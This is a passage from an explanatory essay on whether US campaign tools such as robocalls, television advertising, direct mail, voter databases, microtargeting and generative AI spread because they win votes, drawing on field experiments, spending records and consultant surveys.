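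In the 2015 edition of their guide to turnout research, Green and Gerber pooled the experiments then available and estimated that robocalls raised turnout by an average of 0.113 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.336 to 0.563. A campaign would gain one vote for every 178 people it called at the top of that range, and lose one for every 298 at the bottom.

The type of election may matter too. *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, the article that accompanies Mann and Haenschen's data, puts the average at 0.58 points in low-profile elections such as primaries and local races. It draws no conclusion about midterm and presidential elections, for which it had only two experiments, both with an estimate of zero. The six-state experiment seems to be in the wrong group, since it is listed as a primary but took place before the November 2014 midterm.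 Moving it would raise the average for midterm and presidential elections to about 0.12 points, with an interval that still includes zero.

### Were human callers better?

Calls from volunteers had a much larger effect on the people who answered. Mann and Haenschen estimate that these calls raised turnout among them by 3.62 percentage points in low-profile elections and 2.28 points in high-profile ones. The robocall figures, however, generally cover everyone on the list. Campaign professionals expect volunteers to reach about 10 to 12 per cent of the people they dial. At 11 per cent, the volunteers' effect across the whole list is about 0.4 points in low-profile elections and 0.25 points in high-profile ones. A robocall might therefore do as much per name as a volunteer's call in a low-profile election, although both estimates rely on old experiments, from when people were more willing to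 answer the phone.

Live calls seem to work because they allow conversation. Before the 2004 election, Ha and Karlan (2008), in *Get-Out-the-Vote Phone Calls*, had a commercial phone bank read different scripts to voters in Missouri and North Carolina. A standard script raised turnout by 1.0 percentage point among people reached. A script with more back-and-forth raised it by 3.3 points, or 2.3 after adjusting for age, past voting and other differences. A longer script that also asked people to mobilise their neighbours raised it by only 1.3 points. Paid callers with a good script did about as well as volunteers usually do, so enthusiasm may matter less than giving the voter a chance to reply. Voters can't reply to a recording, and the robocall experiment in the same two states that year found no effect.

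Calls from volunteers can also change people's minds. *Persuasion and Persistence* (Nickerson, 2025) describes an experiment that Barack Obama's re-election campaign ran in 19 states in early 2012. Volunteers dialled about 345,000 numbers and completed calls to 16 per cent of them. An outside firm then surveyed both the people assigned to receive a call and a matched control group. Among respondents who named a candidate, 48.1 per cent of those assigned a call chose Obama, compared with 46.0 per cent of the control group. Volunteers had reached 38 per cent of the respondents assigned a call, so the difference implies a gain of about 5 points among people reached. About four-fifths of the effect remained six to ten weeks later, but a survey at 12 weeks found no effect.

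Obama's volunteer operation had been famous since 2008, but Nickerson calls it "untested". The campaign also had a reason to make calls whether or not they won votes, since it needed to keep its volunteers busy until the autumn. Unlike most buyers of robocalls, it ran a large test early enough to use the result.

Both parties also used volunteer calls on a similar scale. *Volunteer Phone Calls Can Increase Turnout* (2006) notes that in Ohio in 2004, Democrats claimed 3 million such calls before Halloween and Republicans claimed 2.5 million. Opponents also converge on effective tools, so both parties' use of robocalls is not evidence that they ignored quality.

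### Did the early experiments miss a real effect?

The economists Daniel Kling and Thomas Stratmann found it "puzzling" that campaigns kept using robocalls despite the research. In *The Efficacy of Political Advertising* (2016), they suspected that researchers had tested robocalls in the wrong way. Most experiments used a single call, while campaigns often contact people several times in the last few days before an election.

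Kling and Stratmann worked with a political consulting firm before the November 2014 election. They started with lists of likely Republican voters in six states and picked people who had voted in exactly two of the previous four elections, on the theory that reminders have the most effect on people who might or might not vote. They randomly assigned each household's phone number to a control group or to recorded calls on one, three or six days. The experiment covered 539,567 registered voters, including others in the same households.

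A single call raised turnout by 0.219 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Calls on three days raised it by a statistically significant 0.65 points, while calls on six days had a smaller effect that was not significant. Across all the groups that received calls, the average gain was 0.32 points, at the edge of significance.

These figures include everyone assigned to the calls. Kling and Stratmann also wanted to know the effect on people who picked up, but those people are more likely to vote anyway. In the groups that received calls, 51.7 per cent of people in households that answered had voted in 2010, four years before the calls, compared with 46.1 per cent of the rest.

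To get round this, Kling and Stratmann sent every household, including the control group, another recorded political call eight months after the election. In both the treated and control groups, 28 per cent answered. Of the people in the treated groups who answered, 82 per cent had also answered at least one call before the election. The later call therefore let them compare people in the treated groups who were likely to answer with similar people in the control group. By this comparison, calls on three days raised turnout by 1.03 percentage points.

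Some of Kling and Stratmann's larger estimates are less convincing. Among people who answered the later call, the average effect of any robocalls was about 0.55 points. When they adjusted for each voter's precinct, it rose to 4.4, more than volunteers usually achieve. Random assignment should already have made the groups similar across precincts, so the adjustment should make the estimate more precise without changing it much. The eightfold increase is therefore a reason to distrust the higher figure.

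The later journal version, *Large-Scale Evidence for the Effectiveness of Partisan GOTV Robo Calls* (Kling and Stratmann, 2022), supports the more modest results. It reports three extra votes per thousand people called overall, seven per thousand among people who got three calls, and no significant effect among those who got six.

It is unclear why six calls should do worse than three. *Repeated treatment in a GOTV field experiment* (Kling and Stratmann, 2020) compared one call with three and found signs that extra calls help in two ways, by reaching people who missed the first and by repeating the message to those who heard it. Six calls should do more of both. The additional calls may have annoyed people enough to cancel the benefit, or chance may have made the three-call result look too good.

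The political scientist Adam Zelizer independently found a gain of similar size in the 2014 Texas primary, averaging 0.6 points with an interval from 0.0 to 1.2. He later published *How Many Robocalls Are Too Many?*, but we can't answer that question from Mann and Haenschen's data because their figure is a single average.

The early experiments could easily have missed an effect of this kind. If about half of the people in each group would vote anyway, an experiment needs roughly 93,000 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 0.65 percentage points. For a gain of 0.1 points it needs about four million. No robocall experiment has come near that size, so the research can't distinguish a useless call from one that adds one vote per thousand people called. However, the 2002 experiment with Latino voters used two calls, and its confidence interval excludes any gain above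 0.4 points. The benefit of three calls may therefore depend on the audience, for example on whether Republicans are hearing from their own side.

### What an extra vote cost

At five cents a call, even a very small effect can be worth paying for. If one call raises turnout by 0.1 percentage points, a campaign has to call 1,000 people to gain one voter, at a cost of $50. The gain of 0.65 points took calls on three days, or 15 cents a person, so a campaign would have to call about 154 people and spend about $23 to gain one voter.

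| Effect on turnout | Calls to each person | People called per extra voter | Cost per extra voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1 | 1,000 | $50 |
| 0.219 points | 1 | about 457 | about $23 |
| 0.65 points | 3 | about 154 | about $23 |

By these figures, calling three times costs about the same per voter as calling once, but yields three times as many voters from the same list. The table is based on one person per phone number. In Kling and Stratmann's experiment, about two registered voters shared each line, which roughly halves the cost. Kling and Stratmann estimated their own cost at $7 to $9 per voter, based on a price of 2.5 cents for each call that reached a person or an answering machine.

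A campaign that called 100,000 likely supporters would gain about 100 voters for $5,000 if the effect were 0.1 points. If three calls produced an effect of 0.65 points, it would gain 650 voters for $15,000. Either gain might decide a very close race. The campaign could also lose votes, since Green and Gerber's interval allows for a loss of more than 300 on a list of that size.

### Why campaigns kept buying them

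The best explanation is that campaigns bought robocalls as cheap insurance. Zelizer told Quartz in 2020 that robocalls were among the least effective ways to mobilise voters, but that in a close race a campaign might think "why not". At this price, robocalls need very little reliability to break even, and a campaign in its last week may have few other uses for the money. This also explains why robocalls were most common in contested places. Quartz reports that nearly 60 per cent of voters in swing states received one before the 2008 election, compared with 47 per cent nationally.

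Robocalls are a low-risk precaution only if failed calls do little harm. Some voters reportedly received 20 calls in a single day in 2006, and Missouri's attorney general received more than 600 complaints about automated political calls in the weeks before that election. The Texas experiment found no sign that the call lost Willett votes, but it tested only one message, from a popular governor. Robocalls can also harm other campaigns, because a voter who is tired of recordings may hang up on the next one, whoever sent it. Garrett reports that some campaigns were already worried that the number of calls was reducing their impact.

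Robocalls probably have a small effect, at least when a campaign repeats them to its own supporters. But the evidence came too late to explain why they spread. Nearly two-thirds of registered voters were receiving them by 2006, eight years before Kling and Stratmann's experiment. Campaigns may have known more than the published research showed, since Mann and Haenschen point out that political organisations have reasons to keep effective tactics secret. Kling and Stratmann also cite a 2005 campaign handbook that recommended two or three contacts in the final weekend, close to the schedule that worked best in their experiment. But the advice was about voter contact in general, so it isn't evidence that anyone had tested recorded calls.

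Sellers helped robocalls spread. Consultants surveying the market found 129 firms that offered robocalls and thought no more than 20 of them were professional political consultancies. In The State News' *Automated calling used in political campaigns* (2006), a marketing executive at one such company conceded that households did not love the calls but said "they're necessary in the arena". Green complained in Undark's *In the Final Push to Mobilize Voters, It’s the Personal Touch* (2016) that firms in the voter-targeting business "can say anything you want". Promotion is unlikely to be the main reason robocalls spread, though, because a million calls at five cents each bring in only $50,000, and a consultant who earns a percentage of spending would earn more by recommending television.

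Of these explanations, only the small real effect would make adoption depend much on how well robocalls worked. Campaigns bought robocalls before good tests existed and kept buying them after discouraging results. Those are two of the patterns that would support the claim about competitive pressure. But as in the two-campaign game, a campaign that thought five-cent calls might win one vote per thousand calls had reason to buy them whatever its rival did. The remark about necessity, made by an executive who was selling the calls, comes closest to describing a fear of better-equipped opponents.

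Campaigns would have found it hard to follow their rivals' spending on robocalls. Garrett looked at 467 expense descriptions that the four congressional party committees filed for 2005 and 2006, and none clearly referred to robocalls. Committees had little reason to be specific, because opponents could read the filings. Staff could still learn of a rival's calls from the voters who received them.

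Campaigns later relied much more on text messages, which are also cheap. Quartz cites one company's estimate that Americans received 70 million political robocalls and nearly 3 billion political texts in September 2020. The higher cost of calling mobile phones rather than landlines, and the rules on calling them, probably explain some of the difference. The shift is therefore only weak evidence that the experiments led campaigns to give up on robocalls.

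## How did television, direct mail and voter data become standard?

A campaign could buy robocalls on a hunch because each one cost about five cents. Television takes nearly half of a typical US congressional campaign's budget, yet campaigns mostly bought it without first looking for good evidence. They tested direct mail much more carefully, because many of the letters asked for money and a campaign could count the donations.

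### Television

Dwight Eisenhower's 1952 presidential campaign was the first in the United States to use short television advertisements heavily. His opponent, Adlai Stevenson, disliked them and did not appear in his own campaign's advertisements. Stevenson lost badly, and when he ran against Eisenhower again in 1956, he appeared in television advertisements. The 1952 result was poor evidence that the advertisements worked, since Eisenhower was a popular general who would probably have won without them.

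Britain has a much longer record of what campaigns bought, because candidates there have had to declare their spending since 1854. Candidates can't buy broadcast advertisements, so the records show how local campaigns changed as radio and television spread. In the 1850s and 1860s, the largest expense was paid staff, including messengers and "men to protect voters". By the end of the Second World War, printing and advertising made up 60 per cent of candidates' spending.

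Average spending by British candidates fell as new media arrived, from about €141,000 per candidate before 1885 to about €5,000 in the elections of 2001 to 2017, in 2017 prices. Legal limits explain part of the fall, but candidates also went from spending an average of 73 per cent of the maximum in the elections before the First World War to 33 per cent in those since 2001. If fear of rivals drove local spending, we would expect candidates to stay close to the maximum. But many campaign managers reported that they had too little money, and national parties took over much of the contest once most homes had television. Some of the rivalry may have moved from the constituencies to party headquarters.

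British candidates who spent more tended to win more votes. When the same person stood several times, each extra percentage point in their share of the constituency's total spending went with about 1.1 per cent more votes, relative to the number of people who abstained. This doesn't prove that the money won the votes, because a candidate who is becoming more popular will also find it easier to raise money.

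Local radio seems to have strengthened the link between campaign spending and votes. The British government stopped licensing new commercial stations between 1976 and 1980, so 89 constituencies got a station just before the freeze and 39 similar ones had to wait until just after it. At the 1979 election, an extra percentage point of spending went with 0.3 per cent more votes in places without a station and 1.2 per cent more in places with full coverage. Candidates couldn't advertise on the stations, so the difference probably arose because local reporters drew attention to whatever the campaigns were doing. Campaigns at the time did hold more events to attract reporters, but they couldn't measure the benefit.

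The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work?* attributes much of the accepted wisdom about television advertising to "unproven hunches and habit", and argues that no candidate will stop advertising just to test it. Rick Perry, the Texas governor who recorded the robocall for Don Willett, came close in early 2006, when he let the same four political scientists choose at random when his television advertising would begin in each media market. They found strong effects on voters' preferences, but the effects faded quickly. American campaigns had been buying television advertisements for more than 50 years before this experiment.

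Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, found much weaker effects. During the 2016 presidential campaign, they tested 49 advertisements in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, they showed some people one or two current campaign advertisements and others a car insurance advertisement, then asked everyone about the candidates. On average, the campaign advertisements moved opinion of the candidate in question by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Attack advertisements had about the same effect as positive ones, and people in closely contested states responded much like people elsewhere.

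The weekly results also show how easily a single test could mislead a campaign. Only 1,000 or 2,000 people took part each week, so the estimates varied a good deal by chance. According to the *Errata* to the paper, the highest was 0.43 points on the five-point scale, nearly nine times the average. A consultant who had tested only that advertisement might have thought it exceptionally powerful.

An effect of 0.7 points could still decide a close election if it lasted until polling day and the other side did nothing. Usually both sides advertise, so much of the effect cancels out, as it did for the bots in the two-campaign game.

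### Direct mail

In 1965 Richard Viguerie, a conservative fundraiser, started a mailing business with the names of people who had given money to Barry Goldwater, the 1964 Republican presidential candidate. The names were copied by hand from public records and became the start of a computerized list that Viguerie could use for other conservative causes. On the left, George McGovern's 1972 presidential campaign raised much of its money by mail. Goldwater and McGovern both lost by landslides, so election victories by its best-known users can't explain why other campaigns took up mail fundraising.

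A better reason was that they could test a letter before paying to send it to everyone. Suppose a letter costs 50 cents and the average gift is $25, so the mailing breaks even if 2 per cent of people reply with a gift. A campaign with a list of 200,000 names sends the letter to 5,000 of them, chosen at random. If 150 people give, the reply rate is 3 per cent and the test makes $1,250. The margin of error is about half a percentage point, so the true rate is very probably above 2 per cent, and the campaign can expect to make nearly $49,000 by writing to the rest. If only 50 people give, the campaign loses $1,250 on the test but avoids an expected loss of nearly $49,000 on the rest of the list.

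Testing a fundraising letter takes far fewer people than running a turnout experiment, because almost nobody sends a campaign a cheque unprompted, whereas many people vote without a reminder. The campaign can also use a code on the reply slip to trace each gift to the letter that brought it in. The money arrives within weeks, soon enough to drop a bad letter.

So campaigns did adopt fundraising mail based on its quality, but only the kind of quality they could count. A letter that frightens supporters may raise more money without improving the candidate's reputation. Like the vendor of the texting bot, a mailing firm that charges by the letter can profit even when a mailing earns its client nothing.

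A campaign that uses mail to change minds can't tell from the number of replies whether it worked. Kalla and Broockman (2017) brought together 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact of any kind usually does little to persuade voters in general elections. They also describe an exception from Oregon, where an organisation that supported abortion rights surveyed voters before the 2008 Senate election to find those who agreed with it, then sent them a mailer saying that the incumbent senator did not. The mailer gave them a relevant fact they may not have known, and it changed how some of them voted.

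Mail can also raise turnout, sometimes by a lot. In a 2006 experiment in Michigan, 37.8 per cent of people voted after receiving a letter that listed whether they and their neighbours had voted in the past, compared with 29.7 per cent of people who got no letter. Most campaign mail puts much less pressure on people, and campaigns had been sending it in bulk for decades before anyone ran an experiment of this kind.

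### Voter data and the Republican pause

The Republicans had better voter data in 2004, which is why Democrats were anxious to build databases two years later. The Republicans then fell behind and did comparatively little about it for eight years. *Prototype Politics* (Kreiss, 2016) traces the careers of 629 people who worked on technology, digital media, data or analytics for presidential campaigns between 2004 and 2012. Of these, 507 worked for Democrats and 123 for Republicans, with one person counted in both groups. The gap between the two nominees' campaigns was wide in every election.

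| Election | Democratic nominee's specialists | Republican nominee's specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 34 (Kerry) | 6 (Bush) |
| 2008 | 131 (Obama) | 15 (McCain) |
| 2012 | 342 (Obama) | 87 (Romney) |

Staff numbers are only a rough guide to what a campaign could do. George W. Bush's 2004 campaign had six identifiable specialists, yet campaign professionals widely agree that its data and systems were better than John Kerry's. Kreiss relied partly on LinkedIn profiles, so he may have missed more staff from earlier campaigns than from later ones. But the Republican Party's own review of the 2012 election also concluded that Democrats had "the clear edge on new media and ground game".

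Kreiss explains the gap by how each party interpreted its defeats. He argues that a party changes course after losing an election its members think they should have won, or winning one by less than they expected. The members then look for an explanation and a model to copy. He calls this model a prototype, a campaign that people in politics come to see as revealing a new way to run for office.

A campaign can become a prototype for others even if it loses. Howard Dean, a former governor of Vermont, built an innovative internet campaign for the 2004 Democratic nomination and lost to Kerry. After Kerry lost to Bush, Democrats came to see Dean's campaign as an example of what they should have been doing. Thirteen people who had worked for Dean or for Wesley Clark, another losing candidate with an innovative internet operation, founded 18 firms and organisations that spread the methods through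 the party. Some of those methods helped Barack Obama win in 2008, and his 2012 campaign also became a prototype.

Democrats copied Dean's campaign even though it had failed, but they could reasonably think that he had found a good tool and lost for other reasons. He had raised a great deal of money online, and online donations are as easy to count as cheques in the post. The episode is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that campaigns adopt tools regardless of quality.

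The Republicans had no such shock after 2004, because they had won and saw little need to invest in what had apparently just worked. John McCain's defeat in 2008 didn't change this, because Republicans mostly blamed the economy and other conditions that no campaign could have altered. They treated Obama's technology as something they had to match only after Mitt Romney lost in 2012, in a race they believed he should have won.

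Political scientists had expected presidential campaigns to match each other's innovations within an election or two, as they had with radio, television and direct mail. But Obama beat the Republicans in 2008 with a large and much-publicised digital operation, and four years later they were still far behind. This is good evidence that rivalry alone doesn't force adoption. Competitive pressure seems to depend on why a party thinks it lost, so a party that blames the economy may feel little of it.

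The parties differed in their circumstances as well as their beliefs about technology. Obama faced no serious primary opponent in 2012 and could start building early, whereas Romney first had to win his party's nomination. Most Republicans seem not to have been looking at the evidence on the tools, so their delay doesn't mean they had judged the tools to be poor. Neither party had good measurements of how many votes the technology was worth, and reviews written after a defeat try to explain the loss but don't measure this.

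### How good were the databases?

The political scientist Eitan Hersh studied data from a major supplier to the Democrats and found that campaigns struggled to identify the voters they most wanted to persuade. Campaigns had hundreds of pieces of information about each person, but a few public facts, such as party affiliation and past turnout, predicted votes much better than the rest. They lacked reliable data on people with little interest in politics or with mixed loyalties, so they often concentrated on known supporters rather than risk sending people the wrong message.

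Suppose a message about abortion wins one vote per 100 among people who favour abortion rights and loses two per 100 among people who oppose them. A campaign sends it to 10,000 people whom a database lists as supporters of abortion rights. If three-quarters of them are supporters and the rest are opponents, the campaign wins 75 votes and loses 50. If only 60% are supporters, it wins 60 votes and loses 80. To break even, the database has to be right about two-thirds of the people on the list. The Oregon organisation avoided most of this risk by asking people directly.

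Much of the work on these databases is correcting them. *Data-Driven Maintaining* (Baldwin-Philippi, 2024) reports interviews with 15 people who had led data or digital work in American politics. One of them, who ran a party's data team, described a fragmented system in which some records were still on paper. Another said that "it's not magic, it's just a lot of hard work". The national parties do most of this maintenance and require candidates who use their files to add any new data they collect. The paper also found that news coverage tended to overlook this work and focus on individual campaigns, which probably makes a winning campaign's technology look more original than it was.

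Smaller campaigns, such as those for a state legislature, don't have to judge whether a voter database is worth building, because the party has already built one and shares it. They may use it simply because it is available, without considering what their opponents are doing.

### Campaign websites in four countries

Parties in other democracies had much the same internet but took it up at different speeds. In *When the Nerds Go Marching In*, the political scientist Rachel Gibson compares online campaigning in the United States, Britain, Australia and France over 20 years and looks for the institutional, cultural and social conditions that drove its development. She describes four phases. Campaigns first experiment with websites, then settle on standard, professional ones. Next they use the internet to organise activists and supporters, and finally to mobilise individual voters with messages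 based on data about them. The four countries followed the same path but differed in how far and how fast they went.

In Britain, no member of parliament had used email to contact constituents in 1994, but 73 per cent had done so by 2002. Candidates' own websites spread more slowly, and about a third of the main parties' candidates still had none in 2010. The United States did not always lead. Lilleker (2016) points out in *Comparing online campaigning* that excitement over Obama's 2008 campaign overshadowed innovations in the French presidential election a year earlier.

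All four countries had competitive elections and access to the technology, so something else must explain why they adopted it at different speeds. One possible explanation is the structure of politics. American campaigns are separate organisations built around a candidate, and many of their staff later move to new campaigns or start firms, while parties keep much more control in the other three countries.

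### Cambridge Analytica and the gain from targeting

Microtargeting means using data about individuals or small groups to choose messages for them. The best-known company selling it was Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm that used the personal data of millions of Facebook users and offered to target voters by personality. Ted Cruz hired the firm for the 2016 Republican primaries and lost to Donald Trump. Trump's campaign then hired it too, and his victory made it famous. The firm advertised more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults. Britain's data protection regulator examined the firm's records and reported in 2020 that this may have been an exaggeration, and that the firm's methods were mostly well known and widely available.

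Targeting by personality may have some effect even if Cambridge Analytica oversold it. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) reports four studies in which advertisements matched to people's personalities had a small but consistent advantage. It estimates that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would lead about 2,500 more people in every 100,000 to rate an advertisement above the midpoint of a persuasiveness scale. These ratings don't measure votes, and many people who find an advertisement persuasive will still vote as they had planned. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that the advantage survived even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

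Simpler targeting may do just as well. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes an experiment by Ben Tappin and four colleagues. They first showed more than 23,000 people a range of video advertisements about an immigration bill or universal basic income, and used the results to train a model to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. They then showed more than 5,000 new people either the advertisement that had done best overall, one chosen at random, or one the model had picked for them.

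When the model used a single trait, such as party affiliation, the advertisements it chose were up to 70 per cent more persuasive than the best general advertisement. Using several traits added nothing. If the best general advertisement moved opinion by 3 points, one chosen using a single trait would move it by up to about 5. The gain varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, pointed out that a shop learns whether its advertisement led to a sale, while a campaign seldom learns how anyone voted. Such a model would therefore be harder to train for a real campaign.

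Language models have made it easy to write a different message for every voter, but experiments haven't found much benefit in doing so. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), messages that GPT-4 tailored to people's politics and demographics were persuasive, but no more so than its best general message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) found that AI messages shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, again with no clear gain from tailoring. Current models may use personal data better than GPT-4 did.

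Outside surveys, the effects of digital advertising look small. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) showed digital advertisements more than 1.1 million times in randomly assigned precincts and found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote. Aggarwal et al. (2023) concluded that even large digital campaigns probably have only modest effects on which side's supporters turn out. But average effects can hide larger effects on particular groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) criticises researchers for neglecting the groups that campaigns actually target, and its own finding is about messages meant to keep people from voting. Targeting may therefore be better at discouraging some voters than at winning others over.

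### Can professionals tell what works?

A campaign without experiments has to rely on the judgement of its staff and consultants. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested that judgement in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*. They measured the effect of each of 172 real messages about 21 political issues, such as cancelling student debt, in a survey experiment with about 23,000 people. They then asked 1,524 political professionals and more than 21,000 members of the public to predict which messages had worked best.

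Both the professionals and the public did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would persuade. The public overestimated the messages' effects, but once Broockman and colleagues adjusted for this, the professionals were no more accurate. Long experience and expertise on the issue didn't help. 91 per cent of the professionals were directly involved in developing messages, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

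Professionals in other fields have done somewhat better. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and behavioural science practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than the public did, although both groups overestimated them. But the political result suggests that a candidate who pays for a consultant's instinct about messages may get very little for the money. It also helps to explain why campaigns copy winners, since they have little other evidence of what works.

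Campaigns have increasingly responded by running their own tests. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through a company called Swayable. The campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Several of the researchers worked for Swayable, which sells such tests, but they analysed its complete archive, so the campaigns couldn't withhold disappointing results.

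The average advertisement moved voting intentions by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races, and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The standard deviation of effects across advertisements was 1.5 points in 2018 and 0.3 points in the presidential race. Common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive explained little of this variation, and features that seemed to help in 2018 didn't help in 2020.

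If the effects of advertisements follow a bell curve, a 2018 campaign that made five and could identify the best one perfectly would gain about 4 points from it, compared with 2.3 from one chosen at random. In the presidential race, the gain would rise from 0.8 to about 1.15 points. Real tests are less precise, and all these effects would be smaller outside a survey. Hewitt and colleagues still calculate that a campaign might do best to spend more than a tenth of its media budget on testing.

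The spread of advertisement testing counts against the idea that competition makes campaigns careless about quality. Swayable, which sells such tests, worked in support of Democrats in 20 of the 36 closest House races in 2022, and in all 11 of the closest Senate races in 2020 and 2022. Other companies sell similar tests, so the true share of close races with testing is probably higher. Pressure from rivals seems to have led these campaigns to measure their advertising more carefully, though they used the tests to choose between advertisements after they had already decided to advertise.

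### Measured results, rivals' victories and sellers

Nobody has measured these three influences on a common scale, so the ranking below is a judgement. In each column, 1 marks the technology that the influence affected most.

| | Measured results | Rivals' victories | Sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct mail** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Voter data** | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Television** | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Direct mail had the strongest measured results of the three, because campaigns could see within weeks whether a fundraising letter had paid for itself. Those figures also limited how much sellers could exaggerate. The campaigns that pioneered direct mail mostly lost their elections. Mail meant to persuade would rank differently, because campaigns had hardly any more evidence that it worked than they had for television.

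Election losses had the clearest influence on the parties' use of voter data. Democrats invested in it after losing to Bush, and Republicans after losing to Obama. Sellers mattered too, since former campaign staff founded dozens of firms, but the parties maintained the main databases themselves. Campaigns also did some measurement, first through online fundraising and later through experiments.

Television's first place for sellers is the least certain ranking. It is based on the percentage fees that consultants earn on airtime, and the figures on consultants' role come from elections between 2010 and 2014, about 60 years after Eisenhower's advertisements. This evidence better explains why campaigns keep spending so much on television than why they started.

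## Is generative AI spreading through campaigns because it works?

Campaigns use generative AI mostly for office work, where it probably saves time. They have also spent well over $100 million showing voters AI-made advertisements, with little evidence that these win more votes than ordinary ones.

### What consultants report

The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), a trade association, has surveyed its members about AI twice. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) reports 213 online interviews from March 2026 and compares them with 200 from spring 2025. In the later survey, Democrats and Republicans each made up 45 per cent of the sample, and more than half of respondents were owners or partners in their firms.

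| Share of consultants who | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| use AI for work at least daily | 34% | 57% |
| use it at least weekly | 59% | 83% |
| call it very effective in improving their work | 24% | 35% |
| call it somewhat effective | 46% | 50% |
| call it not effective | 14% | 11% |
| have had problems with accuracy or reliability | 62% | 66% |

The margin of error was 6.9 percentage points in the first survey and 6.7 in the second, so the margin for a change between them is nearly 10 points. The rise in daily use is far larger than that, but the rise in "very effective" ratings is only just larger, and the rise in accuracy problems could easily be due to chance. Members also chose whether to answer, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to.

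Accuracy was the most common problem in both years, but the tools may still have become more accurate between 2025 and 2026. Respondents reported which problems they had encountered, and heavier users have more chances to encounter one. Suppose a tool makes a serious mistake once in 100 uses. Someone who uses it ten times has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a mistake. If the rate falls to one in 1,000 but the person uses the tool 500 times, the chance rises to about 39 per cent.

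These results are consistent with consultants trying AI on tasks such as memos, finding that it helps, and using it again. The tools also improved a good deal between the two surveys, so someone who gave up on them in 2024 had a reason to try again. A consultant can tolerate frequent mistakes if they are easy to spot and fixing them takes less time than writing the memo from scratch.

The same results could also arise if consultants started using AI because their competitors did, then rated it well because they had paid for it and built it into their routine. The ratings are consultants' opinions, and nobody measured the work. AAPC concludes that increased use is driving more positive views of AI's impact, but people who already like AI may use it more.

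Most of the increase in favourable ratings seems to have come from people who had no opinion before. The share calling AI effective rose by 15 percentage points, while the share calling it ineffective fell by only 3. The share giving neither answer fell from 16 per cent in 2025 to 4 per cent a year later. Either explanation could account for these newcomers. To separate the two, researchers would have to survey the same consultants for several years and record which tasks they stopped giving to AI.

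Clients don't appear to have forced the change. Although 56 per cent of consultants said clients or prospective clients had asked about their use of AI in the past year, only 12 per cent said most had. The survey found that clients were not set on either using AI or avoiding it. Consultants felt some pressure from outside politics, since 44 per cent thought their industry was behind others in adopting AI and only 5 per cent thought it was ahead.

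### "Essential to compete"

A smaller survey included a more direct question about competition. *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that 74 per cent of 68 campaign professionals, split about evenly between the parties, said AI would be essential to compete within the next election cycle or two. Four consultants and newsletter authors ran the survey online. Even with a random sample of 68, the 74 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about 10 points, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI are probably more enthusiastic about it than their colleagues.

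We also can't tell from this answer why respondents think AI will be essential. Someone who has saved ten hours a week with it might say so, and so might someone who has seen no benefit but worries about an opponent who has. The answer is also a prediction about future elections, so a respondent could believe it while thinking today's tools are poor.

A third of the respondents had no AI policy, meaning no rules about which tools staff could use, what data they could put into them or who had to approve the results. This could be a sign of haste, though Katie Harbath, one of the survey's organisers, attributed it to campaigns forming quickly, closing down soon after the vote and lacking clear policies on many things. Either way, a campaign without rules for checking AI's work will probably be slow to learn how often the AI makes mistakes.

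Professionals seem to be choosing which tasks to use AI for. In the June survey, 77 per cent used it to increase production and about two-thirds used it for research and monitoring the news, but only 23 per cent used it for voter targeting. When AAPC asked its members how AI had helped them most, 38 per cent named drafting proposals and other internal material, 37 per cent named summarising large amounts of text, and 16 per cent named creative content such as videos and graphics. The lower enthusiasm for uses that outsiders can see suggests that consultants may not be adopting AI merely to look modern.

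### How much campaigns spent on AI-made advertisements

Outsiders can see advertisements, and spending on AI-made ones grew very quickly in 2026. The best running count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University. It counted 33 AI-made advertisements in its first tally, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and 164 by September, in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the October figures and the group's 2024 total of less than $50,000.

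| Count | Advertisements made at least partly with AI | Spending to show them |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million |
| September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million |
| To 11 October 2026 | 220 | more than $137 million |

The researchers looked for advertisements that carried an AI disclaimer or that news media or the tracking firm AdImpact had reported as containing AI material. Their coders also watched for AI visuals and for deepfakes, which show a real person saying or doing something they did not, and the team confirmed what the coders flagged. AdImpact then estimated how much the sponsor had spent showing each advertisement on broadcast television, streaming services and websites.

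This method misses a lot. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said that it catches obvious deepfakes, such as one of Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate for governor of Maine on the back, but not subtler uses. An editor who replaces stock footage of a handshake with an AI-made handshake leaves few clues. No federal rule requires labels on such advertisements, and only 27 per cent of those in the October count had a disclaimer. The count also covers only video, so it leaves out scripts and fundraising emails that staff drafted with AI.

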